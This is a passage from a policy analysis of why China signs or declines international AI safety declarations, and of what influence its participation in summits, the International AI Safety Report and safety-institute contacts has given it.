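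There is little sign that the summits have helped China against American export controls. The Bletchley and Paris texts do not mention technological barriers, and Quartz reported that in June 2026 the controls still kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's advanced processors. Chinese delegates did not press the issue very hard at either summit, and Beijing has used its strongest language in its own documents and at its own conference.

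China could have objected to the controls in a speech without signing anything, so this explanation does not account for its signatures. China may still have wanted other governments to hear the complaint, especially those that fear Washington might one day restrict them too, even if it never expected a summit to lift the controls. American moves in 2026 to limit foreign access to the most advanced models made the complaint more persuasive.

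The leadership's main response to the controls at home has been to try to do without American technology. At the April 2025 session, Xi called for a concentrated effort to master advanced chips and basic software. Paul Triolo, who also contributed to DigiChina, read this as a direct response to what Beijing probably considered an existential threat. If that effort succeeds, China will have less need to win the argument about the controls at summits.

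The rivalry over technology helps explain China's refusal in Seoul, which the other motives cannot explain. If Beijing believed Washington was already using "security" to hold back Chinese technology, it could easily suspect that safety tests from American and allied institutes would become another way to do that, though no Chinese official has said so.

### The contrast with Washington

Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit three weeks later, China signed the joint statement and the United States declined to. Basu describes a wider American retreat, including cuts to the State Department's work on cyber diplomacy and withdrawal from bodies such as the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet. China could now look cooperative just by signing,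 as it had at Bletchley, where few people had found its signature remarkable.

Analysts largely agree that Beijing saw an opportunity in the American retreat. Chatham House considered it "no coincidence" that the white paper appeared during a G7 summit and amid doubts about American leadership. Toner expected the retreat to keep international engagement prominent in Chinese AI policy. Lu applies the same reasoning to safety, arguing that a country that wants credibility as a leader has to address dangers that worry others, whether or not it shares the worry. If so, some of the evidence that China is concerned about AI also suggests that it cares about its reputation.

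Concern for its reputation is the best available explanation for Beijing's decision to send a vice premier to Paris. The host was pleased to have him, the summit declaration committed signatories to little, and the new American administration was about to irritate the Europeans. Sending a more senior envoy made the contrast between China and the United States easier to see.

A desire to set itself apart from Washington cannot explain what China did before 2025. Beijing endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the military text in The Hague, but so did Washington. Beijing might still have wanted to avoid looking obstructive, but that weaker motive should also have led it to sign in Seoul.

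The meeting on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026 is the strongest evidence against the reputation motive. The United States declined to endorse the text there, so China could have repeated its success in Paris by signing, but it declined too. Reputation may still matter to Beijing when it has little to lose by signing, as in Paris, but in A Coruña it evidently mattered less than whatever China disliked about the text.

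### Ministries, scholars and companies

In 2024 Sheehan found several parts of the Chinese state competing for leadership on AI governance, but all of these explanations treat Beijing as a single decision-maker. The internet regulator, the science ministry and the industry ministry have all shaped China's rules, and the main economic planning agency has become more involved. Leading a delegation abroad is a way for a ministry to show the others that AI governance is its responsibility. The science ministry had that chance at Bletchley through Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher.

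Scholars have different reasons to go. Academics sit on government advisory bodies in China and often have more influence over AI policy than company executives do. Singer and colleagues argue that Bletchley and the international statements on extinction helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy debates. Zeng also served on the expert panel for the international safety report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another prominent computer scientist, were senior advisers on it. A scientist who wants stricter rules at home can return from such work with better arguments and higher standing.

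Companies can also act differently from the government. At the Seoul summit, Zhipu AI joined the developers' safety pledge, while China declined to sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu's chief executive had already signed a statement on red lines for AI with Yao and others in Beijing that March. Singer and colleagues do not say what the company hoped to gain, but a young developer looking for customers and partners abroad has an obvious interest in appearing beside OpenAI and Google.

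In a one-party state, surely no vice minister signs an international declaration on his own authority, but senior leaders can approve a proposal without sharing the motives of the people who made it. The science ministry might want the role, the Foreign Ministry a platform for Xi's Initiative, and the scholars a serious discussion of risk, while the leadership agrees because it sees no harm in signing. This may be the most realistic account of an ordinary signature such as the one at Bletchley, but it is very hard to test because the public record does not show which ministries argued for or against signing.

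### Testing the motives against the cases

For that reason the table leaves out the bureaucratic explanation. Each cell gives the outcome to expect if that motive had been decisive and, in brackets, whether it happened.

Commentators cite Bletchley most often, but it is almost useless for choosing between motives, because China would have attended and signed under any of them. WAICO is not much more useful. China's refusals are more informative. Only suspicion of the United States would predict what China did in Seoul, and none of the five motives would predict what it did on military AI. All five are reasons to take part, whereas a refusal may depend mainly on what a text asks a government to do or reveal. Paris and New Delhi fall in between, because the signatures fit most of the motives but the rank and activity of the delegations help to separate them.

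| Motive | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers' meeting, 2024 | Military AI, 2024 and 2026 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What China did* | Attended and signed | Attended, did not sign | Endorsed neither text | Sent a vice premier and signed | Sent a vice minister, signed, kept a low profile | Founded it with 28 other states |
| Fear of exclusion | Sign (yes) | Sign (no) | Endorse (no) | Sign (yes, but a junior envoy would have done) | Sign and protect its influence (partly) | Build a forum nobody can shut it out of (yes) |
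| Concern about AI risk | Sign (yes) | Sign (no) | Endorse (no) | Ask for more on safety (partly, through CnAISDA) | Ask for more on safety (little sign of it) | Include safety in its aims (yes) |
| Leading the Global South | Speak up for developing countries (yes) | Sign with India and Kenya (no) | No clear expectation | Send a senior envoy with new offers (envoy yes, offers no) | Make a strong showing (no) | Create a body for developing countries (yes) |
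| Resisting US controls | Complain about barriers (yes, indirectly) | Reject tests led by the US and its allies (yes) | No clear expectation | Complain about barriers (little sign of it) | Complain about barriers (little sign of it) | Build ties outside American control (yes) |
| Reputation | Sign (yes) | Sign (no) | Endorse, especially in 2026 (no) | Sign and send someone senior (yes) | Sign (yes) | Present it as a service to the world (yes) |
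| *Does the case separate the motives?* | No, it fits all of them | Yes | Yes, it counts against three | Partly, by the envoy's rank | Partly, by the low profile | No, it fits all of them |

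## Has taking part given China influence?

Another part of the exclusion argument is that China joins AI initiatives to preserve its influence over them. Influence here means a change in a text, an institution or another party's conduct that would probably not have happened without China. The presence of something Beijing wanted in a declaration is not enough to show influence, because other governments may have wanted it too.

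### Four texts compared

The Seoul column describes the ministers' statement, which China discussed but did not sign.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm | Plans for thresholds of severe risk, with examples | Praise for the earlier summits | No mention of frontier AI; voluntary measures on security |
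| The UN's role | Only its development goals | Development goals and a Security Council resolution on weapons | Support for its planned AI dialogue and scientific panel | No mention |
| Capacity building | A welcome for helpful policies | Joint research and training with developing countries | An urgent need, and a platform for projects | Skills, and cheaper access to AI resources |
| Open source | Nothing | Nothing | A focus on open models, within national rules | Useful "where appropriate" |

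The Paris statement was much closer to Beijing's wishes than the Bletchley Declaration, but a year later the drafters in New Delhi dropped all mention of the UN. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". China has asked for a UN role in AI more consistently than for almost anything else, so the omission counts against the view that it is gaining influence, though China still endorsed the text. The drafters did add a phrase Beijing likes about "respecting national sovereignty", but India and the United States guard their sovereignty just as closely, so the phrase may not reflect Chinese influence.

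The wording on frontier risk became more detailed in Seoul and almost disappeared in Paris. The change suited China if it had objected to the Seoul text's risk thresholds.

### Who else wanted these changes

The Seoul leaders' session is a useful check on China's influence because China had no part in it. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU called for bridging digital divides, put the UN first in a list of bodies to work with, and looked forward to a report from the UN's advisory body on AI. The Bletchley Declaration contains much less about the UN. Evidently, a group of mostly rich American allies did not need China to persuade them to include this language.

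The later hosts also had their own reasons to support openness. France is home to Mistral, which releases open models. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data essential for the Global South. Chinese diplomats say much the same, but a large developing country without a leading AI laboratory would have its own reasons to want these things. Many of the countries that co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution could have pressed for them at a summit.

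The Paris statement's lines on open models and capacity building were already in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated three days before the summit, so Vice Premier Zhang's visit cannot have produced them. Chinese officials may have asked for them earlier, but no published draft shows an amendment from Beijing.

American preferences explain the New Delhi text better than Chinese ones do. The White House had rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration doesn't mention the UN or set any rules. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, who took the wide endorsement, "especially from the US, which held out in Paris", as a sign that AI companies approved of the agenda. The Indian government delayed publishing the declaration by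 a day to collect more signatures. A host who wants as many signatures as possible will avoid anything that a major power would refuse to sign. This gives China some influence over what drafters leave out, but the United States has at least as much.

The Paris statement's mention of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was also in the draft of 7 February, is more likely to reflect Chinese influence. The drafters probably included it because China asked or because France wanted to please its guest, but China gained little from it.

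China may also be the reason the ministers in Seoul left out the leaders' references to "democratic values" and the G7's code of conduct. But Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates adopted the ministers' statement, and they may have been just as reluctant to commit to democratic values.

DeepSeek may have done more than Chinese diplomats to get open models into the Paris text, since it released R1 less than three weeks before the draft of 7 February. But the French negotiators may have written the line on open models before R1 came out.

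Britain's decision to keep the testing agreement for a separate meeting at Bletchley also meets the definition of influence, because Britain would have had less reason to divide the day if China had not attended. But Beijing would not have wanted this kind of influence.

### Chinese experts on the International AI Safety Report

Bletchley gave China one lasting position, a seat on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The countries at the summit commissioned what became the report, and each of the 30 nations that Britain had invited could nominate a panel member, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*. China therefore has its seat because Britain invited it to the summit, though Liz Truss wanted Sunak to withdraw the invitation.

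*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) names Zeng Yi as China's nominee, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) again lists him among its authors. China's position hardly changed between the two editions, except that no Chinese company reviewed the second.

| Role | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Government nominee on the panel | China and the United States each have one | China has one; the United States does not |
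| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among 32 | The same two, among 24 |
| Writing group | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation | Ng again |
| Company reviewers | Zhipu AI, among 14 | No Chinese company among 18 |

These roles carry limited power. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the independent writers had full discretion over the content. The writers make no policy recommendations. A panel member can point out a mistake or ask for a missing study to be included, but the writers can ignore the comment. Ng helped write both editions and had more say over the text than Zeng, but China's government did not nominate Ng.

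Comparing the two editions gives a rough test of Chinese influence. The 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, the subject closest to Beijing's argument about developing countries. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, and dropped that section. China's Foreign Ministry would probably have preferred to keep it. Yao and Zeng may well have been content with the narrower scope, since both have warned in public about the most extreme risks.

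Chinese scientists have a stronger formal position at the UN than on Bengio's panel. Fudan University (2026) reports that two of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel come from China, including Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Members of the UN panel co-wrote its first output, a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, whereas China's nominee to Bengio's panel only comments on other people's drafts.

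The British government also expected members of the Bletchley report's panel to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. For Zeng, who sits on a national committee on AI governance, this meant bringing an internationally written account of AI risk to people who advise the Chinese state.

### CnAISDA and the foreign institutes

Chinese researchers founded CnAISDA to talk to foreign AI safety institutes, so its contacts are a fair measure of what China has gained. More than 70 people attended its closed meeting in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, they included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of safety standards and the role of safety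 institutes. The organisers' account names no foreign institute and reports no joint test or agreement.

Established institutes work together much more closely than this. When leaders agreed on the network in Seoul, without China, the UK government said members would share information about models' limitations, capabilities and risks, and would monitor safety incidents. In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed a partnership between their institutes. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions sharing information on frontier risks and exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. CnAISDA has, at most, discussed how such work might be done.

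British policy in 2026 did not favour a larger role for China. In April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Other governments had become interested after the British institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. The institute planned to share its advice on evaluations with its counterparts at a meeting that July.

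China and Britain began a formal government dialogue on AI in 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China described it as a sign of growing mutual interest in safety. But days before the first session, the Chinese ambassador, Zheng Zeguang, complained that "some in the UK" risked "overstretching the concept of national security" at the expense of scientific cooperation. Bletchley may have made the dialogue easier to arrange, but two large governments could have started one without a summit.

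### What Chinese companies have promised

The summits have had a clearer effect on Chinese companies. The AI developers that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit included three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. Each developer was to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not stay below it, it would not develop or release the model.

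An alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the domestic pledge, which 17 companies signed. In broad terms, the companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks.

Singer and colleagues call this a domestic version of the Seoul commitments and see it as an example of foreign ideas taking hold in China because they suited Chinese interests. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much the foreign ideas added. Chinese regulators already required safety assessments of generative AI, so companies would have had safety teams and tests anyway. The ideas about frontier risk owe the most to the international discussion. CnAISDA is a stronger example of foreign influence, since it probably would not exist in its present form if Britain and the United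 States had not founded their institutes first.

It is easier to establish who signed these pledges than who has kept them. Singer and colleagues recorded the signatures but did not investigate whether companies did what they had promised. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies worldwide that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but the count does not show whether those companies follow their frameworks.

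In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a member of CnAISDA, published safety evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A Chinese institution was therefore willing to publish unflattering findings about leading Chinese companies. But CAICT made most of its reported results anonymous, which makes it harder for outsiders to hold a particular company to its promises. Testing a released model also cannot show whether its developer would have held back a more dangerous one.

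### Does it pay to include China?

Sceptics can point out that hosts hoping to change China's conduct have obtained little beyond a few company pledges and some discussion. China has not agreed at any summit to let foreigners test a Chinese model, and it declined to sign the only text that included plans for shared thresholds. Meanwhile, the invitations gave China publicity at home and abroad.

Sceptics also worry about security. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese organisation was funding research into AI and other subjects on behalf of China's state security service. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects the organisation funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The alert was about research funding and does not show that China learned anything secret at a summit. A plenary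 session exposes very little, but joint testing of advanced models could expose much more. The security objection is therefore stronger against the closer cooperation that supporters of inclusion hope for than against the summits held so far.

Supporters of China's participation reply that the most serious risks exist regardless of who attends the meetings, and that rules agreed only among Western governments would not bind a Chinese laboratory that lost control of an AI system. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, and argues that this requires the support of both the United States and China.

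*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, October 2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor shares its frontier models. Cooperation could start with warnings about accidents, which reveal less than a joint test. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for this kind of work on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China had stolen AI technology.

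Testing is hard to arrange even between American companies. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same country did not reach an agreement on public models, a Chinese company is unlikely to open an unreleased one to a British or American institute soon.

Foreign institutes can already do part of this work without Beijing's help, because they can download many leading Chinese models and test them as thoroughly as they like. This weakens the claim that no arrangement can work without China, at least for models that Chinese companies have released. Institutes would still need Chinese cooperation to test systems that a company is training or uses only internally, and they would need more of it if Beijing restricted foreign access to some of China's best models, as it has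 considered doing.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sceptics judge what the summits have produced, while supporters argue about what a future arrangement would need. An agreement on advanced AI may need China even if inviting China to summits has done little to bring one closer.

Sceptics and supporters of China's participation would also look for different evidence. Sceptics should reconsider if a Chinese developer let foreign evaluators test an unreleased model, or if Beijing reported an embarrassing accident. Evidence that China had used shared safety research to improve its weapons would strengthen their case. Supporters would feel vindicated if a warning from Beijing helped another country contain an accident, or if a Chinese model caused the kind of harm that other governments had agreed, without China, to prevent. They should have doubts if China attended every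 meeting for years without accepting any commitment that others could check.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics' doubts about what the summits have achieved, but not their concerns about inviting China, which has had few downsides. Britain will not have to decide whether to invite China to the G20, because China is already a member.
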